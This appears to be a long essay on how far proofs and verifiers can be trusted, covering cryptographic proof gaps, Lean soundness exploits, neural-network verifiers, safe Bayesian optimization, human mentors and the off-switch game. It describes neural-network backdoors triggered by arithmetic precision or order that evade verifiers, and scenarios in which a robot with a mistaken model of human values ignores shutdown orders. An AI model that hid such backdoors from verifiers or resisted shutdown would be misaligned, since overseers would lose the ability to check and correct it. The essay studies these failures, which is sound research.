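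Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu noticed the problem in 2018, when they reread the proof for educational purposes. They thought OCB2 was secure and tried to fix what looked like a tiny gap in the proof, but after several attempts they found a way to forge messages. Two weeks after they published it, Bertram Poettering reported that OCB2 also failed to keep messages secret, and three days later Tetsu Iwata announced a method for recovering the full text. The four combined their results in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019). The simplest forgery takes one encryption and one decryption, always succeeds, and works with any block cipher.

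The error had stood for 14 years. During that time other researchers published a second proof, which needed weaker assumptions about the cipher, and the attacks contradict that proof too. In January 2019 the standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019) announced that OCB2 should no longer be used, and the edition of the standard that ISO (2020) published the next year omits it. A repaired version, which has a proof, masks certain blocks on both sides. It needs one extra elementary operation per message and is incompatible with the old version.

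These attacks do not work against OCB3, the 2011 successor, but its proof had a smaller gap. OCB3 requires a nonce, a value the sender never reuses with the same key. One step of the proof assumes that a number computed from the nonce is never zero, a condition the theorem did not mention. The specification allows nonces of fewer than six bits, for which the number is zero. *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces*, by Liénardy and Lafitte, describes a case in which the theorem limits an attacker's advantage to less than 2^(−121) but the true figure is 1/8. Requiring at least six bits solves the problem. Few users were probably at risk, because the designers had noted in a footnote that nonces would be longer in practice, and several public implementations require longer ones.

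The proof for OAEP was incomplete for about six years. OAEP prepares a message for encryption with a function such as RSA, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Bellare and Rogaway introduced it in 1994, and it became the industry standard for RSA encryption. Many people believed it had a proof of security against an attacker who can have any ciphertext except the target decrypted, even after seeing the target.

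Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered*, first circulated in 2000, showed that nobody had given such a proof. Bellare and Rogaway had correctly proved one technical property of OAEP and then claimed, without proof, that security followed from it. That property guarantees security only if the attacker stops asking for decryptions after receiving the target ciphertext.

Proofs of such results usually show that a simulator without the secret key could have produced the same decryptions, so the attacker learns nothing from them. Bellare and Rogaway's simulator looks up every hash value computed so far, including one that the sender used to make the target and that the attacker does not have. The simulator therefore has more information than the attacker, and its success does not show that the attacker could have produced the decryptions without help.

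Shoup also proved that no standard reduction can fill the gap for OAEP in general. He designed a variant, OAEP+, with a complete proof. RSA-OAEP, the version in use, turned out to be secure in the random oracle model, but "essentially by accident", as Shoup puts it, because of special algebraic properties of RSA. He sketched a proof for one setting of RSA, and Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues soon covered the others in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*.

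The repaired theorem is true but weak, because its reduction turns an attack on OAEP into a much slower method for reversing RSA. If an attacker computes each of OAEP's two hash functions 2^60 times, the method from Fujisaki and colleagues' reduction may need about 2^120 RSA computations. By the usual estimates, breaking 1024-bit RSA, a common size at the time, takes about 2^80 operations, so the theorem does not rule out such an attacker at that size. About fifteen years after OAEP's introduction, *Beyond Provable Security* presented a computer-checked proof that also corrected minor errors in the published versions.

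In all three schemes, the mistake was in the step connecting two results. The lemma about masking was correct, and so was the technical property of OAEP, but nobody had verified that the scheme met the lemma's condition or that the property implied security. A reader can easily miss such a gap because the results on either side look familiar. A proof-checking program doesn't accept the theorem until someone has supplied that step.

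### How a proof checker can accept a false statement

Lean, the language in which AI agents wrote the compression program lean-zip, includes many large programs that help people find proofs. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks every step of the finished proof. If a bug in a search program or a bad suggestion from an AI model leads to an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. For an ordinary proof, users therefore need to trust only the kernel, which is easier to get right because it is small. An independent checker, which is another kernel written by different people, gives further protection because a false proof could pass both only if they had matching errors.

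A kernel can still have a fault. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a checker for Lean written in Lean, reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3 during its release history. A few appeared in Lean 4, after its developers extended the kernel to make it faster.

AI has made it easier to look for such bugs, and several were found in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any statement, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes, such a program already had more direct ways to do this. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people or programs that might cheat.

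The next bug attracted more attention because it came with a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that this is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

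skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the account that Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, gave of what went wrong. Lean users can define new types of data, and a definition may have parameters, which are blanks for the user to fill in. For certain nested definitions, the kernel generates an auxiliary definition and checks that. If the original never used one of its parameters, the parameter vanished from the auxiliary version, and the kernel never checked what the user had put there. A malformed expression in that place was enough to derive a contradiction, and every statement follows from a contradiction.

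Lean's normal front end catches the malformed expression, so triggering the bug required bypassing the front end and sending the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls it an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who had also run the lean-zip experiment, reduced Kumar's proof to a short example and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it in version 4.32.2 the same day.

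nanoda did not have this bug. It had a different one, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which its developer had fixed a week earlier. Kumar's proof was arranged so that the expression the kernel skipped was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. It also got past comparator. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 therefore advise anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

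The double exploit shows that a second checker protects better against accidental errors than against deliberate attacks. Suppose each of two checkers has a fault that an accidental error would trigger once in 10,000 times. If the faults are unrelated, an accidental error gets past both about once in 100 million times. Those odds don't apply to someone who knows both faults and can build a proof that triggers them together. Kumar still needed two distinct bugs, and one of them was already fixed in the current version of nanoda, which would have rejected his proof.

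Checkers can also share a bug. lean4lean, the checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for handling these definitions was ported from the kernel's. The notes for Lean 4.33.1, from 21 August, list a fix for another kind of malformed definition that the kernel's checks could miss. According to Lean's later notes, some of the kernel bugs affect users of comparator unless they also run an external checker such as nanoda.

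*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which the security firm Trail of Bits published in September, describes a fault outside the kernel. Lean has a shortcut, native_decide, that lets a proof run compiled code and rely on its result. For one function that extracts part of a text, the compiled code did not match the logical definition. If a user asked for a single byte at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole original. A user could therefore prove in Lean that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, and use that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

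The fault was in compiled code that the kernel doesn't check, as was the memory overflow in lean-zip's runtime. Anyone who uses native_decide adds the compiler to the trusted base, which a reader can see by having Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. The developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

These bugs don't put ordinary checked proofs in doubt. Soundness bugs are rare, the developers fixed these quickly, and each exploit took deliberate work in an obscure part of the system. Lean is also not the only proof assistant to have had them, and the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many others.

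*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* is less reassuring about deliberate deception. It reports that anyone who reviewed Kumar's proof, including the AI model Claude, could see that the proof was a cheat. Kumar had published it partly to promote his company, which uses Candle, a proof checker that has a proof of correctness. But the post offers a wager that within a year a false "proof" of this kind will survive both human and AI scrutiny. Honest proofs could remain just as reliable even if that happened. The risk is greatest when a proof is too long to read and its author, human or machine, benefits just from having it accepted.

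### Verifiers that reason about exact arithmetic

Engineers use other programs to certify neural networks. A common aim is to prove that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer. For an image x* and a distance ε, the claim is that

f(x) ≥ 0 for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε,

where f(x) is the lead of the correct label over its closest rival. A verifier is sound if it confirms this only when it is true. The difficulty is that f is a function of real numbers, and computers round almost every number they calculate.

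Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that a certificate can be false if the verifier neglects rounding errors in the network's arithmetic. They searched the regions around particular images where a verifier had certified networks, and found images that the networks misclassified when run. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding in the verifier's own calculations. They built networks with hidden misbehaviour that a leading verifier failed to detect, and showed how to add such a backdoor to any network.

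More careful verifiers fix the second problem by rounding outwards. They replace each number with a range and widen the range whenever they round, so that it always contains the exact result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that this is not enough, because users run the rounded network and not the exact one.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 is 1, but 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 is 0, because the computer can't store 2^53 + 1 and rounds it to 2^53. A verifier that uses the first order gets a range containing only 1, which is correct for the exact sum but excludes the 0 that a computer using the second order would produce. Doing the verification in exact arithmetic would give the same wrong range.

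The order of additions in a neural network depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once. On some systems it varies from run to run. Szász and colleagues took a network that recognizes handwritten digits and added backdoors that respond to numerical precision or to the order of addition. The network classifies 98.11% of test images correctly while a backdoor is inactive and 0.11% while it is active. They ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, then tested eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, on those networks and a precision-sensitive one.

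| Test network | Trigger | Environments where it misbehaved | Set-ups that missed the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic | Every test at the chosen precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | Many orders of addition | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | Fewer orders | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | Very few orders | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Two environments may differ only in how many images a network processes at a time. With one library on a graphics processor, Order1 got almost every image wrong when it processed them one at a time, and 98.11% right when it processed ten at a time. All the verifiers caught the failure, because their ranges happened to include the bad result. Szász and colleagues also attributed the four successes on Order2 to luck, since they had proved that these methods cannot guarantee correct bounds when the order is unknown.

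They also proved that the method gives correct bounds if the network always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If any order is possible, the verifier would have to find the worst one. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't always find it, and they suspect that the problem is computationally intractable in general. They offer no practical verifier, but suggest that future ones make strong assumptions about where the network will run. Fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit, may be another solution.

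The experiments do not show how often certificates fail for networks that nobody has tampered with. Every network in the table had a deliberate backdoor, and Order3 never misbehaved in any tested environment. If a company trains its own network, the certificate would probably fail only for an input very close to the edge of what the verifier can certify, since ordinary rounding errors are tiny. A certificate gives little protection to a company that buys a network from a stranger, unless the certificate covers the computer that the network will run on.

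### The dispute over whether programs can be proved correct

Computer scientists and philosophers were arguing about the reliability of such proofs long before these cases. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to students, found simpler versions and used the result in their own work, and errors tend to surface along the way. They argued that this trust doesn't depend on deriving the theorem by formal logic, and wrote that "for almost all theorems no such deduction ever took place or ever will".

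De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody would want to read and check proofs about programs, because such proofs are long and tedious and contain few ideas worth passing on. The specification of a real program may be as complicated as the program, and programmers change their code so often that a proof soon applies only to an old version. They thought a programmer whose verifier printed "verified" would have to take the result on faith.

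Edsger Dijkstra dismissed an early version of the paper as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". A more substantial reply is that a program can check a proof that people can't read in full. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Trail of Bits mentions, has 13 million lines of Lean, and no community of mathematicians will ever read them all. A reader only needs to understand the statement of the theorem and its definitions, and to trust the kernel, which thousands of other proofs also rely on. Mathematicians can then apply the social process to much less text.

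The work of putting a proof into machine-checked form also used to be a good reason not to try. In 2008 Thomas Hales estimated that one page of textbook mathematics took about a week. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, see proof assistants as a way to narrow the gap between how mathematicians define a proof and how they use one in practice.

For 14 years, cryptographers read and built on OCB2's proof and standardized the scheme without noticing the error, so the social process was much less reliable than De Millo and colleagues' account suggests. But that process did eventually catch the error, when two people reread the proof for their own education. People also found the Lean bugs by trying out each other's work, with AI models helping them search.

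The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He thought that the lack of readers was a practical problem people could overcome, and that the real obstacle was the two meanings of the word "program". It can mean an abstract set of instructions, which a mathematician can reason about with certainty, or something that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way. The machine's behavior is a matter of cause and effect, which people can learn about only by observation. Fetzer concluded that a proof could never be a completely reliable guarantee of a running program's performance, even in theory. Cohn reached a similar conclusion about VIPER a year later.

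Ten computer scientists protested in a joint letter that Fetzer had misrepresented what people who verify programs try to achieve. The logician Jon Barwise replied more calmly that the problem arises whenever people apply mathematics to the world. A calculation about a bridge is also about a model of the bridge. Engineers still do the calculation, but they also test the steel and check the model against real bridges.

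Fetzer was right that a proof cannot make a program's behavior on a physical machine certain, and Szász and colleagues' networks are a good example of a machine departing from the mathematics. But his argument applies equally to all programs, including CompCert and the compilers without proofs. CompCert did much better than those compilers in the Csmith tests, and that difference is more useful to an engineer choosing a compiler than the fact that neither kind is certain to work correctly.

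## How far can smoothness and mentor access be relied on?

Fetzer's point about programs and machines applies even more strongly to learning agents, because theorems about them also depend on assumptions about the world around the machine. Most of the published guarantees rely on two of these assumptions, smoothness and mentor access. Smoothness means that a small change in a situation or setting makes only a small difference to the result. Mentor access means that someone competent answers when the agent asks for help.

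### When are two states similar?

Local generalization lets Plaut and colleagues' agent reuse a mentor's answer in a similar state. They defend it by arguing that transferring knowledge between similar situations seems fundamental to intelligence. They rely on an encoding that places similar-looking cases far apart when the cases carry different risks, as 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray might.

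The local generalization assumption is hard to violate if taken literally. Suppose each state is a digital X-ray with 256 brightness levels between 0 and 1. Any two different images are then at least 1/255 apart. Payoffs never differ by more than 1, so the assumption holds with L = 255 whatever the images show. But to keep the payoff lost by reusing an answer below 0.01, the agent would need a threshold of 0.01/255, which is smaller than the distance between any two different images. It would have to ask the mentor about every image that was not identical to one it had already seen. The assumption helps only if L is small, which depends on how the states are encoded.

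Raw pixels are a poor encoding because a harmless change can move an image farther than a medically important one. In an X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, adding a spot that might be cancer, covering 300 pixels and changing each by 0.2, moves the image a distance of 0.2 · √300, or about 3.5. Brightening the whole original by a barely visible 0.01 is harmless but moves it by 10, almost three times as far.

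An encoding that measured spots and ignored overall brightness would do better, but someone has to know that spots matter. Two patients' records may be identical except for one line about a penicillin allergy. Doctors know that this line changes the treatment, so engineers can give it a large weight. Before anyone had discovered such allergies, engineers would not have known to do this. Local generalization is therefore most plausible where people already understand which differences are dangerous, and much harder to defend for hazards that nobody has met yet.

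The agent needs only distances, not the encoding, and Plaut and colleagues consider these easier to obtain, though far from trivial, but they still have to be right. In one dimension, with d = 10, a million steps and all constants set to one, their bound allows about 4,400 steps on which the agent's default differs from the mentor's choice. With L = 1, the check for unfamiliar states limits the damage on each of these steps to 0.1%. If the check mistook an unfamiliar state for a familiar one on 1% of these steps, the damage from about 44 errors would have no such limit. Misjudging every distance by a factor of two would matter much less, because it would only double the regret bound.

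### Neural networks as judges of similarity

An agent that works with images would probably compare them using a neural network, which turns each image into a list of features. These comparisons can be badly wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They changed each colour value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

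A simple calculation shows how tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a network's score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the most harmful direction changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 150,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score changes by about 10.

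Adversarial examples are compatible with local generalization when the mentor is human, because a human would call both pictures a panda. If the mentor is itself a neural network, its answers may change abruptly between nearly identical images, and the assumption may not hold for any useful value of L. An agent with a human mentor can still go wrong if the network it uses to measure distance is inaccurate. The agent asks an unnecessary question if the network places two similar images far apart, and it may act in an unfamiliar state without asking if the network places two very different images close together.

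Networks make the second kind of error too. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that they could change what almost any image depicts without changing the network's internal features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem affects a whole family of detectors, those that use a classifier's features or confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two, and an aeroplane may happen to have those features. The network can then be confident about the aeroplane and place it near its training images. There is no simple fix, because nothing in the training required the network to recognize aeroplanes as different.

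### SafeOpt and the guessed bound

Safe Bayesian optimization shows what can happen when a proof needs a measure of smoothness that its users don't have. Engineers use it to tune machines by experiment, for example to find the best settings for a robot's controller without trying any that would damage the robot. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the best-known method. It counts a setting x as safe if its performance f(x) is at least a threshold h. The engineer supplies at least one safe setting to start from, and each test gives a slightly noisy measurement of f.

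1. A statistical method called Gaussian process regression produces an estimate of f and an uncertainty for every setting, including untested ones.
2. SafeOpt subtracts β times the uncertainty from the estimate to get a lower limit ℓ(x).
3. It adds a new setting x′ to its safe list if ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x already on the list, where d is the distance between settings and L limits the slope of f.
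4. It then tests the most uncertain setting among those on the list that might be the best or might allow the list to grow.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting. It holds if the lower limits are correct, which requires a large enough β. A valid choice is

β = B + N,

where N depends on the noise, the data so far and δ. B is an upper bound on the norm of f, a number that measures the function's complexity and grows as the function gets larger or varies more rapidly.

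Nobody knows how to obtain B for a real machine. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical bound. Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem, because SafeOpt may then be unable to confirm any new setting as safe, and it is unclear what counts as very large. As far as they knew, every implementation had replaced β with a rule-of-thumb value such as 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the guarantee.

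They tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10, for which a valid β is at least 10. They first drew 10,000 sets of noisy data for each function and used β = 2. On average, the true function went outside the limits meant to contain it at one or more inputs in about 27% of the data sets. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times per function, with δ = 0.01 in the versions that calculate β. The table also includes LoSBO, the alternative they propose. Final performance is the share of the possible improvement over the safety threshold that a method achieved.

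| Method | Runs with an unsafe test, average | Same, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

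The row for B = 2.5 shows how a wrong guess can go unnoticed. The theorem limits the failure rate to 1% for each function, but SafeOpt's rate on the worst function was more than 13 times that. Because its average rate was below 1%, someone who tested it on many functions and looked only at the average might conclude that the guarantee held. An engineer tuning one robot has only one function and cannot tell beforehand whether the failure rate on it will exceed 1%.

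The correct bound prevented every failure, but nearly a third of the runs never started. This gives users a reason to choose a smaller one, especially if they have seen the method work that way. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a 2026 review, notes that such rules of thumb may still make a system usefully cautious in practice, which is a fair reason to use the method but does not support its safety guarantee.

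### Replacing the norm with a limit on slope

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, does not need the norm. It requires a limit L on the slope of f and a limit E on the measurement error. After measuring y at setting x, it adds x′ to the safe list if

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The proof is that the true value at x is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most L · d(x, x′) between x and x′, so f(x′) is at least h. If the limits E and L are both right, every test is certain to be safe. The statistical model still determines which safe setting to test, so a poor model can slow down the search but can't make it unsafe.

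Suppose the safety threshold is 0, a setting's measured performance is 0.8, the noise bound E is 0.1 and the slope bound L is 2. LoSBO then treats every setting within 0.35 of the measured one as safe. If the true slope can reach 4, performance at the edge of that range could be as low as −0.7. LoSBO's safety therefore also depends on the value of L that someone supplies.

In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so LoSBO had a correct bound in every run, while two versions of SafeOpt ran with deliberately poor values. The table shows that LoSBO works well when L is known, but the results don't show how often engineers would get L right. The test functions also had only one adjustable setting.

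Engineers can at least interpret L, the limit on slope. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge each case. Estimating L from experiments on the machine would be circular, because those experiments would already have to be safe. Control engineers have long worked with limits on slope, and have already used a version of the method to tune a car's steering controller.

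Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, consider a slope limit about as hard to obtain as the norm, and point out that functions tend to be least smooth in unsafe regions. Their example is a system that multiplies its distance from a target by a factor *a* at every step. With *a* = 0.9999, the system slowly approaches the target, but with *a* = 1.0001 it moves away exponentially. After 100,000 steps, a starting distance of 1 has shrunk to about 0.00005 in the first case and grown to about 22,000 in the second, although the two settings differ by only 0.0002. A slope limit covering this change would have to be at least 110 million, and LoSBO would then hardly move from its starting point.

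Tokmak and colleagues propose estimating the norm from the data. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses their norms to choose B. In a test on 200 artificial functions, B was too low for only two, well within the 10% failure rate they allowed. They also tuned a real pendulum for 30 rounds without an unsafe experiment. But their proof assumes that the norm of the unknown function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones. They acknowledge that nobody has access to the true distribution, so this assumption is also prior knowledge about f. Still, unlike a fixed guess, their B adjusts as data come in.

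*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows many more types of noise but still assumes a known norm, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known bound on the norm. Researchers can replace one smoothness assumption with another that is easier to check, but the Heaven or Hell problem shows that they can't do without assumptions altogether.

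### Smoothness without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut keep the limit on slope but let the agent abstain instead of asking a mentor. The risky option earns at most 1 and is known to be good at one input. In a run of T steps, the agent considers the risky option only within a distance of ln T from that input and always abstains farther away. It divides this region into small cubes and keeps choosing the risky option in each cube until the average reward there, with allowances for chance and slope, shows that the cube is harmful.

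The agent therefore takes the risk at least once in every cube it visits, and only the slope limits how much it can lose by doing so. For a run of a million steps, the radius is about 14, so the agent can lose at most about 14 · L in a single attempt. With L = 1, about 14 good steps make up for the loss. With L = 100,000, the agent could lose more in one step than it could gain in the entire run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed length of run, since the agent can make up for any error if the run is long enough.

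They prove that regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · p,

where σ² measures the noise, n is the number of dimensions and p is the probability that an input falls outside the trusted region. An agent that always abstains has regret of at most T. If we set L + σ² and the hidden constant to one and ignore the last term, the bound beats always abstaining only after about 24 million steps in one dimension, and after about 10^390 in ten.

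The theorem also requires the inputs to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the averages the agent has collected may no longer describe the images it receives. Liaw and Plaut list drifting inputs and rewards that are not smooth as limitations. The theorem also assumes that abstaining is harmless, which is reasonable for a program that can leave an X-ray to a doctor but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

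### What the theorems ask of a mentor

Where no harmless way to abstain exists, an agent may need a mentor. The theorems of Plaut and colleagues require quite a lot of this person:

- The mentor is available at every step, including the last.
- The answer arrives before the agent has to act in that step.
- The mentor follows one fixed policy, so the same state always gets the same answer.
- That policy belongs to a class that the agent knows in advance.

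The guarantee doesn't require the mentor to be right, so an agent that perfectly copies a mentor's dangerous habit has no regret. This matters most in unfamiliar states, because those are where the agent asks for help. An agent that asks a doctor about unusual X-rays may get a wrong answer one time in ten, even if the doctor misreads only one X-ray in a thousand overall.

The theorem covers a mentor who makes the same mistake every time, but not one who is inconsistent. Suppose fatigue leads a mentor to approve an action in the morning and reject it in the same state at night, and only one of the answers is safe. Because the distance between the two states is zero, local generalization would require both answers to be equally safe, which is false for any value of L. No policy in the agent's class can match both answers either.

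### How people supervise machines

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car travelling at 70 miles per hour. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car at that speed covers about 60 to 800 metres. The situations were not urgent, so the study didn't measure how people react in an emergency. But with response times this long, a driver can't serve as a mentor for an agent that makes ten decisions per second, unless the agent can wait safely for an answer.

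The number of questions is also a problem. At ten decisions per second, a million steps take about 28 hours. In one dimension, with constants set to one, Plaut and colleagues' bound allows about 32,000 questions in that time, or about one every three seconds. Many drivers would need longer than that to answer each one.

People's answers can also depend on a machine's suggestions, which conflicts with the assumption that the mentor follows a fixed policy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Plaut and colleagues' agent could avoid this influence by asking the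 mentor without revealing its default action, but a backup driver can't avoid it so easily because she sees what the car is already doing.

Success in these theorems means that the agent's questions become rare, but a mentor who is rarely asked may get worse at answering. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the practice they need to handle them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested this with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. A mentor for an AI system would mostly need these mental skills.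 Regular practice cases might preserve them, but would take more of the mentor's time.

### Learning when to ask

An agent with a perfect mentor still has to ask for help at the right moments. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, including Plaut, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a set of tests for this skill. A "novice" program masters easy versions of a task, such as a small maze, and then faces harder or different ones. At every step, it can act itself or hand control to an expert and take a penalty. It has no access to the expert during training, so it has to work out from its own experience when it is likely to need help.

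The researchers compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three. Asking for help at random, at a suitably chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The researchers also tested Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map familiar inputs into a small region and flags anything that falls outside it. Simple measures of the novice's confidence did significantly better than this detector in 10 of the 19 environments.

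To find out how much the ordinary methods could be improved, Danesh and colleagues trained another program to decide when to ask, with access to the real expert and the test tasks. It did substantially better than the best ordinary method in 10 environments. In 15, it worked better when given the raw situation than when given only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. The researchers suggest that a program trained only to act alone doesn't develop useful signals of its own uncertainty. This makes it less likely that Plaut and colleagues' distances can be obtained from the features of an existing network.

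These results measure average reward minus a penalty for asking for help, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters. An agent that asks at random on half of all steps may get a good average, but it will miss a single fatal moment half the time. The experts were programs, which never get tired or distracted, and each request for help carried a fixed penalty. The researchers left out environments where they couldn't properly imitate the test conditions during training. Real supervision would probably be harder in all of these respects.

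### Why an agent would accept supervision

Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help because it is programmed to. An agent that instead chooses whatever it expects to be most valuable might ignore its supervisor. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2017) studied this possibility in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, is unknown to the robot. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

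If the person is perfectly rational, she allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is worth at least as much to the robot as the better of acting at once and switching off. Suppose the action's value, U, is 1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, and waiting is worth 0.8, because the person blocks the action when U is −2.

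The result changes if the person makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability p, waiting is worth 0.8 − 1.2p, so the robot does better by acting at once when p is above one third. For a more confident robot, which believes that U is positive with probability 0.99, that threshold falls to about 2%. The incentive to defer therefore depends on how uncertain the robot is and how reliable it believes the person to be.

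The guarantee also depends on the robot's beliefs being reasonable. If a programming error leads the robot to rule out negative values of U, it learns nothing about U from an order to switch off and can only conclude that the person has made a mistake. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructed several scenarios in which errors in the robot's model of human values remove its incentive to obey. In each case the robot reasons correctly from its model, so better reasoning would not help. As with the Bayesian agents, the guarantee fails when the robot's hypotheses exclude the truth.

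Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot's uncertainty about what people want can give it a reason to accept correction, and Carey's examples don't contradict this. But people most need an off switch when a designer has made a mistake, and some of those mistakes also remove the robot's reason to obey it. Carey therefore argued for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. Engineers would have a much better chance of checking such a module than an entire model of human values.

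## Can proofs cover an AI system acting in the open world?

Carey's proposal would need a proof about only one small module. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) aims for a quantitative safety guarantee for an entire AI system that acts in the world, even if nobody understands how the AI works inside. The 17 researchers, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

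### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three parts:

- *The world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI produced a given output. It should include uncertainty about its own accuracy.
- *The safety specification* defines which of those outcomes are acceptable.
- *The verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, for the AI or its output. The result holds relative to the world model.

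Suppose a large neural network plans routes for a warehouse robot. The world model could contain the floor plan, the robot's braking distance and limits on how fast people move. The specification could forbid the robot from touching anyone while moving. The robot would follow a route only after the verifier had proved that no behaviour allowed by the world model leads to a collision. The proof would be about the route rather than the network, so the network could be arbitrarily complicated.

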